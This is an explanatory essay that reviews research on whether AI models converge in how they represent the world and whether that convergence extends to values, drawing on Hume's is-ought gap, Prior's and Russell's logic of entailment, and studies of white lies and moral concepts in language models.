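# The Is-Ought Gap and the Convergence of Values in AI Models

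## What does it mean for models to converge in representations or in values?

The is-ought gap is the philosopher David Hume's point that conclusions about what ought to be do not follow from premises only about what is. Capable AI models tend to represent the world in similar ways even when different teams train them on different data, and a common explanation is that they are all learning the structure of the same world. There are signs that models' preferences and choices are becoming more alike as well. The is-ought gap bears on whether the same explanation could cover both kinds of convergence. The answer also depends a good deal on what it means for a model to have a value, and for two models to have the same one.

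### Models, vectors and neighbours

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. It uses a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of training that set these strengths. In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of material, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the same vein. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers, or collect people's judgements of its outputs and reward the kind that people prefer. A value could enter a model at either stage, through the text or through the developer's choices, so it matters which stage a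 piece of evidence concerns.

Each layer of the network turns the text into a long list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. This list is the model's representation of the text. It is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. Within one model, similar inputs get similar vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of the word "dog", whose vector is fairly close to those for "pet" and "furry" and further from the one for "molasses".

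Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, because they may differ in length and the four-hundredth number in one model has nothing to do with the four-hundredth in another. Researchers can instead compare which inputs each model places close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) treats a representation as a function f that gives each input x a vector f(x), and measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, which grows as the two vectors come to point the same way. To score two models on a list of inputs, researchers find the k inputs that each model places nearest to each input, calculate the share that the two sets have in common, and average that share over the list. If k is 2, and one model places "cat" and "wolf" nearest to "dog" while the other places "cat" and "hamster" there, then "dog" scores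 one half. Two models with identical neighbourhoods score 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calculates that unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average by chance for n inputs, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs.

The method even works for models that take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models, then checked whether pictures that are neighbours in a vision model's representation have captions that are neighbours in a language model's representation.

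### The hypothesis and its extension to values

Representational convergence is the growth of this kind of similarity as models become more capable. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, it leads to a shared statistical model of reality, meaning the probabilities of the events in the world that produce the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are, on this view, like different shadows of the same events, and models that become good enough at predicting them end up representing the events themselves. The hypothesis is contested. After correcting the measurements for model size, Gröger and colleagues find that only the agreement about which inputs are near each other holds up.

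Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to values in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. More capable models had more similar utility functions. Because descriptive representations in large models tend to converge with scale, the team speculated that evaluative representations might too, driven by pretraining data.

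That guess is the extension claim. It takes up only a couple of sentences in a long empirical paper and is imprecise. Mazeika and colleagues compared patterns of choice across models, but the claim is about representations. The cause they name also differs from the one in the Platonic hypothesis. Training on much the same internet data and learning how the world is are different reasons for models to become alike, even if the similarity scores are equal. A weak version of the extension claim is only that values converge with scale, while a strong version is that they converge for the reason descriptions supposedly do, because something in the world favours one answer.

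### What two models could share

If a friend bakes a bad cake and asks how it tasted, calling it delicious is a white lie. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test of whether language models understand such lies, distinguishes altruistic white lies, which may leave the liar worse off, from those that benefit both people. The lie about the cake could be either kind, depending on whether the liar then has to eat more of it.

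Two models might share a value concept, which is a representation of an evaluative notion such as cruelty, fairness or well-meant dishonesty, whether or not it guides what the model does. The neighbour test applies to value concepts too, with actions as inputs instead of animals. It checks whether telling a friend that her cake is delicious lands near admiring a child's clumsy drawing and far from selling a car with bad brakes. At least some models do show a similar pattern. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), which worked mainly with one small model, found that a flat boundary in its vector space separates white lies from malicious ones.

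Broader moral distinctions are present before any post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven base models for five moral concerns from a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, it found a direction in the model's representation space by averaging the vectors for relevant scenarios and subtracting the average for contrasting ones. In all seven models and for all five concerns, Reddit posts that people had labelled with the concern tended to lie further along its direction than comparison texts did, although in the weakest cases the separation was only a little better than chance.

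A model's concept of value may not cover the same things as the human one. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, had people rate sentences for morality and for grammar, and found the two sets of ratings almost unrelated. In many of the open models they tested, immoral content lowered a sentence's grammar rating. One small Qwen model gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to +10. Two models could share a concept with this flaw and still score as perfectly aligned with each other.

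Predicting human evaluations is a separate ability. For the cake, it means estimating how many people would forgive the lie, or where they would place it between wrong and virtuous. Models appear to do this well on familiar material. On the 68 sentences that Cho and colleagues used, the moral ratings of three open models correlated with average human ratings at between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the prompt asked the models to rate the sentences and didn't mention what people would say, so the high correlation could come from good prediction or from a tendency to judge as people do. Any study that asks only for ratings has this ambiguity.

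The match is also more fragile than the correlations suggest. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared human and model ratings of moral scenarios before and after rewording, and found a considerably weaker correlation for the reworded items. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Most of the models broadly reproduced the human ranking of the physician's character. But people rated the physician's wish to help others about the same in both cases (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale), while every model rated it higher when the physician reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Similarly, a model could correctly predict that people forgive the lie about the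 cake but misjudge what motive they attribute to the liar.

Then there is what the model itself would say to the friend. An evaluative disposition is a tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others when the model answers or acts. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used the cake as one of their test cases. Each vignette states how many stars out of five the speaker privately gives the cake, and the model picks one of eight things to say about it. In the third-person version the question is what the speaker would be most likely to say, which is close to prediction. First- and second-person versions put the model in the position of an agent or an assistant, which comes nearer to testing its own disposition. The researchers then account for the choices with a weighted sum:

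total utility = a × informing + b × pleasing + c × appearing

"Informing" is how well the phrase conveys the true opinion, "pleasing" is how good it makes the listener feel, and "appearing" is how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. In an earlier study, people trying to be both honest and kind spoke indirectly, and might describe a one-star cake as "not amazing".

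The weights a, b and c summarize a model's disposition, and they differ between models. Murthy and colleagues gave two small, openly available models, a Qwen and a Llama, the same further training on the same feedback data, and Qwen still gave more weight to informing than Llama did. They conclude that the starting model has a more lasting effect than the feedback. This is suggestive, but both models had already gone through their makers' post-training when the experiment began, so the difference need not date from pretraining. The reported weights also average over the three versions of the question, so they mix disposition with something nearer to prediction.

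Researchers in this field use "elicited values" to mean the dispositions they measure by asking a model to choose, rank or judge, such as the utility functions of Mazeika and colleagues. A model may or may not act on these values when it isn't being asked such questions.

A person can easily have a value concept and predict other people's judgments without being disposed to act accordingly. A strict follower of Immanuel Kant, who held that lying is always wrong, knows what a white lie is and can predict that most people will forgive one, but still will not tell it. Nothing obvious prevents the same in models. The extension claim becomes controversial when it is about dispositions, since a claim about value concepts or prediction adds little to the claim that models converge in how they describe the world, including people.

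### Why facts might leave values open, and why they might not

The objection to the extension claim is that agreement about the facts leaves values open. Suppose two systems have the same world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen. Both predict that the friend will wince at the truth but get over it, and that she will serve the same cake to guests on Saturday if no one tells her. One system tells her and the other does not. On this view, neither is mistaken about the world, and no further fact about cakes or friendship would show that either is. This is Hume's gap applied to machines. The same distinction appears in the mathematics of choice. In the framework that Mazeika and colleagues use, an agent values an uncertain prospect at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The world model supplies the probabilities and the utility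 function supplies the utilities. The formula works with any utilities, so two agents could agree on every probability and still want different things.

Defenders of the claim answer that people's value judgments are themselves facts about the world. People have very often written down how they feel about kind lies, in novels, advice columns, apologies, and arguments over whether somebody should have been told. A model that predicts such text well has to learn its regularities, including which lies people forgive. Yu and colleagues interpret their results on base models similarly, as a sign that moral structure can emerge from the statistical regularities of language alone. On this account, nobody has to derive an "ought" from an "is", because the values are already a pattern in the data. Every good predictor will find that pattern, and better predictors will find it more exactly, so their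 values should converge as their descriptions do.

Which side is right determines what agreement between models is evidence of. Suppose ten models from ten companies all reply to the friend that her cake is lovely. They may have learned this from the same web pages, from human raters with similar instructions, or from one another's outputs, which developers sometimes use as training data. In that case the tenth model adds almost nothing to the evidence of the first. Quanta Magazine notes that representations raise the same problem, since models that share training data may agree only because they have all learned its quirks. Agreement across different datasets, and even more so across words and pictures, is better evidence of features of the world behind the data. If the structure of the world fixed values, the ten models' agreement would be evidence of something beyond their shared training,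 and an eleventh model trained independently on quite different material should give the same answer. If it does not fix them, the eleventh model's answer depends on what its developers happened to train it on.

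## Why do models come to represent the world alike?

The explanation for the strong version of the extension claim comes from an argument about descriptions. Huh and colleagues first gave reasons to expect that few good representations are available to capable models. They then proved that, in a simplified world, certain learners arrive at the same representation whatever kind of data they see.

Both steps concern a model's kernel, the table of inner products for every pair of inputs, K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩. Two models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions can have the same kernel, because the table records only how similar the inputs are to one another. The nearest-neighbour score uses only which k inputs have the largest entries in each row.

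### Three pressures towards one representation

A network that only has to tell cats from cars can go by fur, wheels or a road in the background. If it also has to tell cats from dogs and parked cars from moving ones, most of these shortcuts fail. Huh and colleagues generalize this as the multitask scaling hypothesis: fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Predicting text involves a great many tasks, since continuing a recipe, a proof or a quarrel each takes different knowledge. This alone doesn't make models alike, because two representations could do well on every task and still have quite different kernels.

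According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. A small network may be unable to express it, and the approximation it learns instead will depend on how the network is built. Two large networks of different designs can both reach the best representation. This requires their training objectives to have much the same optimum, which Huh and colleagues assume but do not prove.

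A network with billions of connections can also fit the data in needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues propose that a bias toward simplicity steers networks away from these. Developers often penalize large connection strengths during training, a method called weight decay, and networks seem to tend toward simple fits even without it. If the bias grows with size, as they also propose, large networks should tend to arrive at the same simple solution out of the many that fit.

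This preference can make a large difference to whether networks form similar representations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied linear autoencoders, very simple networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Doubling the first number in every representation and halving the weights that read it leaves every output of such a network unchanged, so no amount of data will settle which version the network learns. But the two versions can differ in which inputs are nearest to each other. The team trained pairs of these networks from different random starting points. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs at any finite size of training set agreed closely about neighbours or distances. With it, agreement became reliable from 4,096 training examples upwards. More realistic image networks depended less on weight decay. With 250,000 training images, all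 96 pairs agreed about neighbours even without it, contrary to the team's prediction.

### From co-occurrence to a kernel

These pressures would explain why models agree. To explain what they agree on, Huh and colleagues imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events, each of which produces observations such as a photograph or a caption. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and others from random ones, and has to tell which are which. It adjusts its representations until nearby pairs have large inner products and random pairs have small ones.

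Let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of getting observations a and b at a random moment, and let P(a,b) be the probability that a nearby pair consists of these two. A random pair consists of them with probability P(a)P(b). If the learner sees equally many pairs of each kind, the odds that a particular a and b came from nearby moments are P(a,b) to P(a)P(b). Training pushes the inner product towards the logarithm of these odds, up to an offset, so that at the optimum

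⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log[P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))] + c

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The offset c, which could in principle vary with a, must be the same for every input because swapping a and b changes neither the inner product nor the mutual information.

Suppose a is a ripe tomato and b is mozzarella, and each makes up a tenth of all observations. By chance, they would form 0.01 of the pairs. If they form 0.04 of the nearby pairs, the ratio is 4 and the mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39. If they form 0.01 of the nearby pairs, the mutual information is log 1, or 0, and seeing one doesn't help predict whether the other is near. The learner therefore gives tomatoes and mozzarella a larger inner product in a world where people serve them together, even though they look nothing alike.

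Now give one learner the photographs and another the captions. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either, then the photographs of tomatoes and mozzarella occur together exactly as often as the captions do. The probabilities are the same, so the two learners end up with the same kernel apart from the constant, and neither has seen the other's kind of data. (The proof also needs the world to be smooth enough for vectors to reproduce its statistics, since inner products can't form just any table of numbers.)

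Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours by counting how often pairs of colours occur together in small photographs. They then arranged the colours so that those that often occur together were close to each other. The layout roughly matched the one that language models learn from text, which resembles how people perceive colours.

The proof doesn't cover next-word prediction, however, which is how large language models mostly learn. Murphy and Brostow (2026) summarize the relevant theory in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Some contrastive objectives fix a representation up to a rotation, which leaves the kernel unchanged. The objective behind next-word prediction fixes it only up to an invertible linear map, such as the doubling and halving described above. Huh and colleagues point to other studies in which predictive models picked up co-occurrence relations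 in practice.

Even two contrastive learners can represent the world differently if they have different objectives. In a small artificial world, Shi and colleagues proved that two common contrastive objectives lead to the same ordering of distances between inputs, but not the same distances. The shared ordering also took a lot of data to emerge. With 268 million examples, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed exactly on the order of the distances among eight inputs, while with 17 billion examples, 94 did.

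### When an observation loses information

The step from photographs to captions needs a bijection, a one-to-one matching in which each observation identifies its event exactly. Suppose that another learner has a black-and-white camera, which breaks this condition because it can't tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Unripe tomatoes also make up a tenth of events, and pairs of an unripe tomato and mozzarella make up 0.01 of nearby pairs. For a learner with a colour camera, the mutual information with mozzarella is 1.39 for ripe tomatoes and 0 for unripe ones. The black-and-white camera merges the two kinds into one, with a probability of 0.2 and a joint probability with mozzarella of 0.05, so there is a single value of log[0.05/(0.2 × 0.1)], or about 0.92. The two learners' kernels therefore differ, even though both have learned perfectly.

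Real captions leave out far more than colour. Huh and colleagues point out that the experience of watching a total solar eclipse is hard to put into words, and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. They suggest that in such cases the information shared by images and text limits how far models will agree. In line with this, they found that language and vision models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

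Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how far better captions can raise the agreement between language and vision models. They gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for each photograph, and agreement with vision models stopped rising between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the order of all the distances, it levelled off at 51–58% of the agreement between one vision model and another. Language models arranged the fine detail much like one another, as did vision models, but the two groups arranged it differently. This suggests that missing information isn't the only reason the two groups differ. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even 500 words fall well short of identifying a photograph.

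### The evidence in 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. They grouped the models by performance on a standard set of visual tasks, then measured how similarly the models in each group represented photographs of places. The most competent models represented the photographs very similarly, while the weak ones varied.

Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models was bolder, since the two kinds had no type of data in common. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to have neighbourhoods more like those of vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means the models shared on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours for each input, against about 0.1 by chance. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference in how the models represent things.

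### Correcting for chance

Gröger and colleagues asked how much of the similarity would remain if there were nothing to find. They shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, recalculated the score, and repeated this many times. This is null calibration. A typical threshold is the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and the corrected score is

(observed score − τ)/(maximum score − τ)

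or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed similarity of 0.4 on a scale that ends at 1, for example, shrinks to about 0.14 if τ is 0.3.

The correction matters most for measures that compare whole kernels. A popular one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses the sizes of all the similarities, including those between inputs that are far apart. Any number in one model's vectors will correlate slightly, by chance, with any number in the other's. CKA in effect adds up the squares of these correlations, so they can't cancel out, and wider vectors contribute more of them. For unrelated models with vectors of d numbers, compared on n inputs, the chance level grows roughly as d/n, which went as high as 8 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated. The neighbour score's chance level depends only on k and n, so width hardly affects it.

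Having more layers can also make two models look more alike than they are. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best match. With a 32-layer model and a 24-layer model, there are 768 pairs that could match well by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore also took the best match in each shuffled version and used those matches to set the threshold.

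Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85, although the distances to those neighbours did not match. The team proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry. They see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models can have the same neighbours without having the same geometry, but not the reverse. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić, a team member, says that they contacted the original authors before publication and that the response was "very constructive".

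Astronomy supplies some independent support. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested eleven families of models on images and spectra of galaxies in *The Platonic Universe*. Models had more similar neighbourhoods, but not more similar global geometry, when the researchers could better read physical properties such as a galaxy's mass from them. This held even between images and spectra, which share almost no low-level statistics. Nobody wrote captions to link the two kinds of data, so the result is harder to attribute to the way people describe pictures.

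### How much the models have in common

Shi and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether models converge globally. They point out that calibrating the best match over all layers lets the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if the best real match is in another layer. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though these figures are unreliable because they come from only three model sizes. When the team fixed the layer in advance, the correction did not change the direction of CKA's trend in any of the four families they tested.

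The same team also found that, at middle depth in the BLOOMZ family, scaling the vectors differently before comparing them reversed the trend with model size, both for shared neighbours (from 0.84 to −0.92) and for CKA.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global is the wrong one. The researchers linked all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length that connects them all. More capable models had more links in common after calibration, which looks like convergence on a global scale. When the researchers also required the lengths of the links to agree, the trend flattened. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the common links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local evidence. On either account, agreement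 about which things are related is much better established than agreement about distances.

Koepke and colleagues question even the agreement about neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. With millions of pictures, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same make. As the collection grew to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs that worked with the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When the neighbourhood always covered the closest 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. Vision and language models seem to agree about broad categories but much less about the differences within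 them.

The trend with ability has a similar history. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer became more like vision models as they got better at reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using cleaner and more informative captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.66 with careful human descriptions and 0.46 with the original study's Wikipedia captions. Cutting the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length was not the main reason for the difference. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with similarity to the vision model, which makes sense if what the models share is knowledge of visible things.

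With the better captions, neighbour scores rose above 0.3, about twice the best score from 2024. Models that work with the same kind of data reach about 0.5. All these studies need access to a model's internals, so they mostly use models that anyone can download. It is unknown whether the trend continues in the strongest commercial models.

Among language models, agreement is much stronger and seems to be global. Murphy and Brostow compared 23 of them from five families, representing each word by the internal direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. In late layers, similarity between families averaged 0.78 on a version of CKA whose chance level is zero, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Similarity within families rose with model size only up to about a billion parameters. But language models are trained on much of the same text, so this result is weaker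 evidence that the world causes the agreement than a lower similarity between language and vision models would be.

The design of a network may also matter. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. Each network received its visual input from a different vision model. The networks that used transformers, the design behind most large models, grew more alike in most environments, while the one that used an older convolutional design stayed apart. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture. But the convolutional version also performed worst on most of the tasks, so it may have stayed apart only because weak models fail in different ways.

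### What the agreement is about

Even if models do converge, that doesn't show they converge on reality. The kernel in the proof contains only co-occurrence statistics. Renaming every event in the imagined world would leave the kernel's numbers unchanged. The kernel also omits the order of events, because the learner treats "a then b" and "b then a" alike. A learner could therefore have the ideal kernel for rain and umbrella use without any information about which one causes the other.

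*Reality and Practice* makes a related objection. It accepts that models converge and that kernels are a reasonable way to measure this, but denies that convergence supports a Platonic conclusion, because the mathematics describes only relations. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it proposes that pictures and words match because people use them together, under the constraints of the physical world. The representation that models approach would then reflect human practice at a given time, and would change as the practice changed.

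*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. On the modest reading, models converge on the statistical structure that generates their data. On the metaphysical reading, they recover the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren argue against the metaphysical reading, mainly with a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose that a mental state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. Correlation can't settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents dogs and badly lit horses and is always right. Similarly, two models' representations could match perfectly even if both models confuse the same things.

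Landau and Keren think that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, and they recommend studying that use. Murphy and Brostow's experiments partly do this. They took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a model trained only on text, used a rotation to map it into a model that also handles images, and added it to the representation of a photograph of a dog. The second model then identified the animal as an elephant. So the two models use their representations similarly, at least for naming objects. This doesn't show that they represent the structure of reality correctly.

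*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests a more modest account, in which models share a list of which attributes each thing has. A tomato is red, round and edible in every model, but one model may give more weight to its colour and another to its taste. Things that share many attributes will be neighbours in both models, but the distances between them will differ, which is the pattern Gröger and colleagues found. Bangachev and colleagues also found that models agree more about common words than rare ones. They put this down to noise, since a model has seen fewer examples of a rare word.

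A footnote in Huh and colleagues' paper leaves room for a modest reading, in which events may be no more than labels for observations and the statistics themselves are the "Platonic reality". Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, made a stronger claim in January 2026, when he told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". He also said that cases of convergence are more telling than cases where it fails, because "the endeavor of science is to find the universals". Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave* who has advised three of the four original authors, thinks the differences are more productive to study. Isola's preference is a reasonable way to choose research topics, but how far convergence goes also depends on the cases where it fails.

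### Conditions for the argument

Whether the explanation carries over to anything besides descriptions depends on which of these conditions still hold there:

- The models face a broad range of tasks that make similar demands. A system that only predicts the structure of proteins may do best with shortcuts that are useless elsewhere.
- Their training objectives have nearly the same best solution, and the networks are large enough to reach it.
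- Where several solutions fit the data equally well, training favours the same one in each model.
- The data concern the same events, with enough examples of each.
- Every observation identifies its event exactly. Otherwise the models can be expected to agree only about what their data have in common.
- Training makes the similarity of two representations reflect how often the things occur together, which Huh and colleagues proved only for certain contrastive learners.
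- The world is what makes the models alike. Huh and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes, including developers' wish to imitate human reasoning and their dependence on the same kinds of hardware.

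## What does Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" establish?

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that moral philosophers begin with claims about what is or is not so, concerning God or human affairs, and then without warning put an "ought" in every sentence. He wrote that an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", and that anyone who introduces one should explain how it can follow from premises of a quite different kind. That it could follow seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

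Hume's complaint about moving from "is" to "ought" comes at the end of a longer argument about what makes people act. The complaint is now usually stated as the logical thesis, that premises only about what is never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. The longer argument depends on the motivational thesis, that beliefs do not move anyone to act unless some desire or feeling is also present. A person can accept one thesis and reject the other, and the two have very different consequences for AI models.

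### The logical thesis and its repair

Stated that baldly, the logical thesis is false. In 1960 the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior found counterexamples that use nothing but elementary logic. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's 2023 book of the same name, presents Prior's point as a pair of arguments. One relies on the rule that a true sentence stays true if you add "or" and anything you like:

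- Tea is popular in England.
- Therefore, either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

If the either-or sentence counts as an "ought" claim, then an "is" has just entailed an "ought". Suppose instead that it counts as an "is" claim. Then it can serve as a premise:

- Tea is not popular in England.
- Either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
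- Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and it has two "is" premises and an "ought" conclusion. The thesis therefore fails whether the either-or sentence is classified as an "is" or an "ought".

These arguments don't give anyone a reason to shoot New Zealanders. Pigden's own repair, from 1989, relies on the fact that the moral half of the either-or conclusion adds nothing to the argument's validity. The argument is just as valid if that half is replaced with "every New Zealander is a hedgehog". Russell's repair is more general. Logicians test an argument by looking for a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In Russell's system, a situation includes the facts and a choice of which possible worlds count as ideal, and "it ought to be that A" is true if A holds in all the ideal worlds. Changing which worlds are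 ideal while keeping the facts fixed doesn't affect "Tea is popular in England", but it makes "Every New Zealander ought to be shot" false if at least one ideal world contains an unshot New Zealander.

Russell calls a set of premises descriptive if no such change affects whether they are all true. The core of her proof is that if descriptive premises hold in some situation, they still hold after any change of ideals, so whatever they entail must also stay true. Descriptive premises therefore never entail a sentence that depends on the choice of ideals, unless that sentence stays true under every change that starts from a situation where the premises hold. Prior's either-or conclusion falls under this exception because the premise about tea makes it true whatever the ideals are. His other argument is not a counterexample because its premises, taken together, are not descriptive. When tea is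 unpopular, whether they are all true depends on the ideals.

The exception also covers a case that Vranas (2010) raised against an earlier version of the theorem in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*. In the standard logic of obligation, "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", because whatever holds in every possible world holds in the ideal ones. The newer theorem allows this entailment because, when A is necessary, no choice of ideals could make the obligation false.

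Russell proves several other barriers by the same method. Claims about particular things do not entail claims about everything, and claims about the past do not entail claims about the future. Pigden argues from these parallels that Hume's barrier is no reason to think that moral claims lack a truth value, since nobody thinks that claims about the future lack one because the past doesn't entail them. The logical thesis is compatible with there being moral facts that can't be deduced from facts of other kinds.

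John Searle tried in 1964 to cross the gap with a more natural argument. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." In saying this he has made a promise, which places him under an obligation, so he ought to pay. The standard reply is that this "ought" has two readings. It may mean that the rules of promising require Jones to pay. That is a fact about a human practice, and an anthropologist who thinks the practice foolish can agree with it. Or it may mean that Jones really should pay, and then the argument needs the further premise that people should do what the practice requires. A language model has a great deal of text from which to learn the first kind of "ought".

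### Training is not a deduction

A model's tendency to tell a friend that her bad cake is delicious is a fact about the model, as is its number of layers. "This model favours kind lies" is therefore an "is" sentence, and the logical thesis does not rule out deriving it from other facts. Training is a causal process that gives a model certain dispositions, much as a season of rowing gives a rower calluses. Because training is not an argument, it makes no sense to ask whether those dispositions follow validly from it.

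Russell's barrier between past and future shows that a missing entailment does little to prevent learners from agreeing. No set of sentences written before today entails a sentence about tomorrow's text. Models trained on old text still predict new text well, and separately trained models increasingly agree in their predictions.

Predictions, however, can be checked against what happens. When a model predicts the wrong word, training corrects it using the word that actually came next. Wrong values are corrected only if people supply the correction, by writing down their evaluations or rewarding some answers over others. So the comparison with prediction shows that values could converge without being entailed by facts, but it isn't a reason to expect that they will.

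The logical thesis does rule out inferring an "ought" from agreement among models alone. Suppose that capable models from twenty laboratories all favour the kind lie. That fact remains true whichever worlds we count as ideal, but the truth of "people ought to tell kind lies" can change with that choice, so by Russell's theorem the agreement does not entail the "ought". The inference needs a further premise, such as that whatever capable and separately trained models agree on is right. Measurements of how much models agree can't establish that premise.

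The theorem is only about entailment, so factual premises might still count as evidence for the "ought", as a long run of sunrises counts as evidence for the next one. Whether agreement is evidence of correctness depends on what causes the agreement, which is the subject of the dispute about the burning cat below.

### Can beliefs move anyone?

Anyone who thinks that Hume's gap keeps models' dispositions from converging needs a premise about causes, and the best candidate is the motivational thesis. Hume used it in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the Influence Argument. He argued that because moral distinctions can influence what people do and reason alone cannot, moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone.

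Hume supports the claim about reason by arguing that reason discovers truth and falsehood, while a desire is neither true nor false because it doesn't represent anything. Reason can affect conduct only when people use it to discover that something they would want exists or to work out how to get it. Hume gives the example of a fruit that looks delicious from a distance but is disagreeable. Someone who goes after it can be mistaken only about its taste or how to reach it, not in wishing for something pleasant to eat.

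*Humean Moral Motivation* defends the modern form of this view, the belief–desire model, in which an action comes from a desire for some end and a belief that the action is a means to it. The division between belief and desire is the same as the division between a world model and a utility function.

Hume also wrote that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." To show that morality binds every rational being, he argued, his opponents would have to prove a connection between knowledge and will that holds in every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ in other ways. He was thinking of the differences between human beings and God. A language model is also a very different mind from a human one, if it is a mind at all, and the burden of proof seems much the same.

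Some philosophers think moral beliefs can supply motives. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, "besire" theorists hold that certain states, especially moral beliefs, are both beliefs and motives. Various rationalists accept that people never act intentionally without a desire, but hold that a belief can create one. On their view, believing that giving $200 to Oxfam is a moral obligation can by itself produce a desire to give it. If something like this is true of models, models that converged on moral beliefs would tend to converge on motives as well. *Against Coercion* (2026) needs a view of this kind for one of its two routes to what it calls natural alignment, in which an AI system discovers objective moral truths and adopts them.

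The usual example on Hume's side is the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments and yet is completely indifferent to them. Opponents can reply that such a person doesn't really judge an act to be wrong, and only means that other people call it wrong. This reply is easy to believe about a language model, since pretraining rewards predicting what people call wrong. But opponents who give it concede that a system could use moral words perfectly without being motivated by moral judgments, which is most of what the Humean needs to show here.

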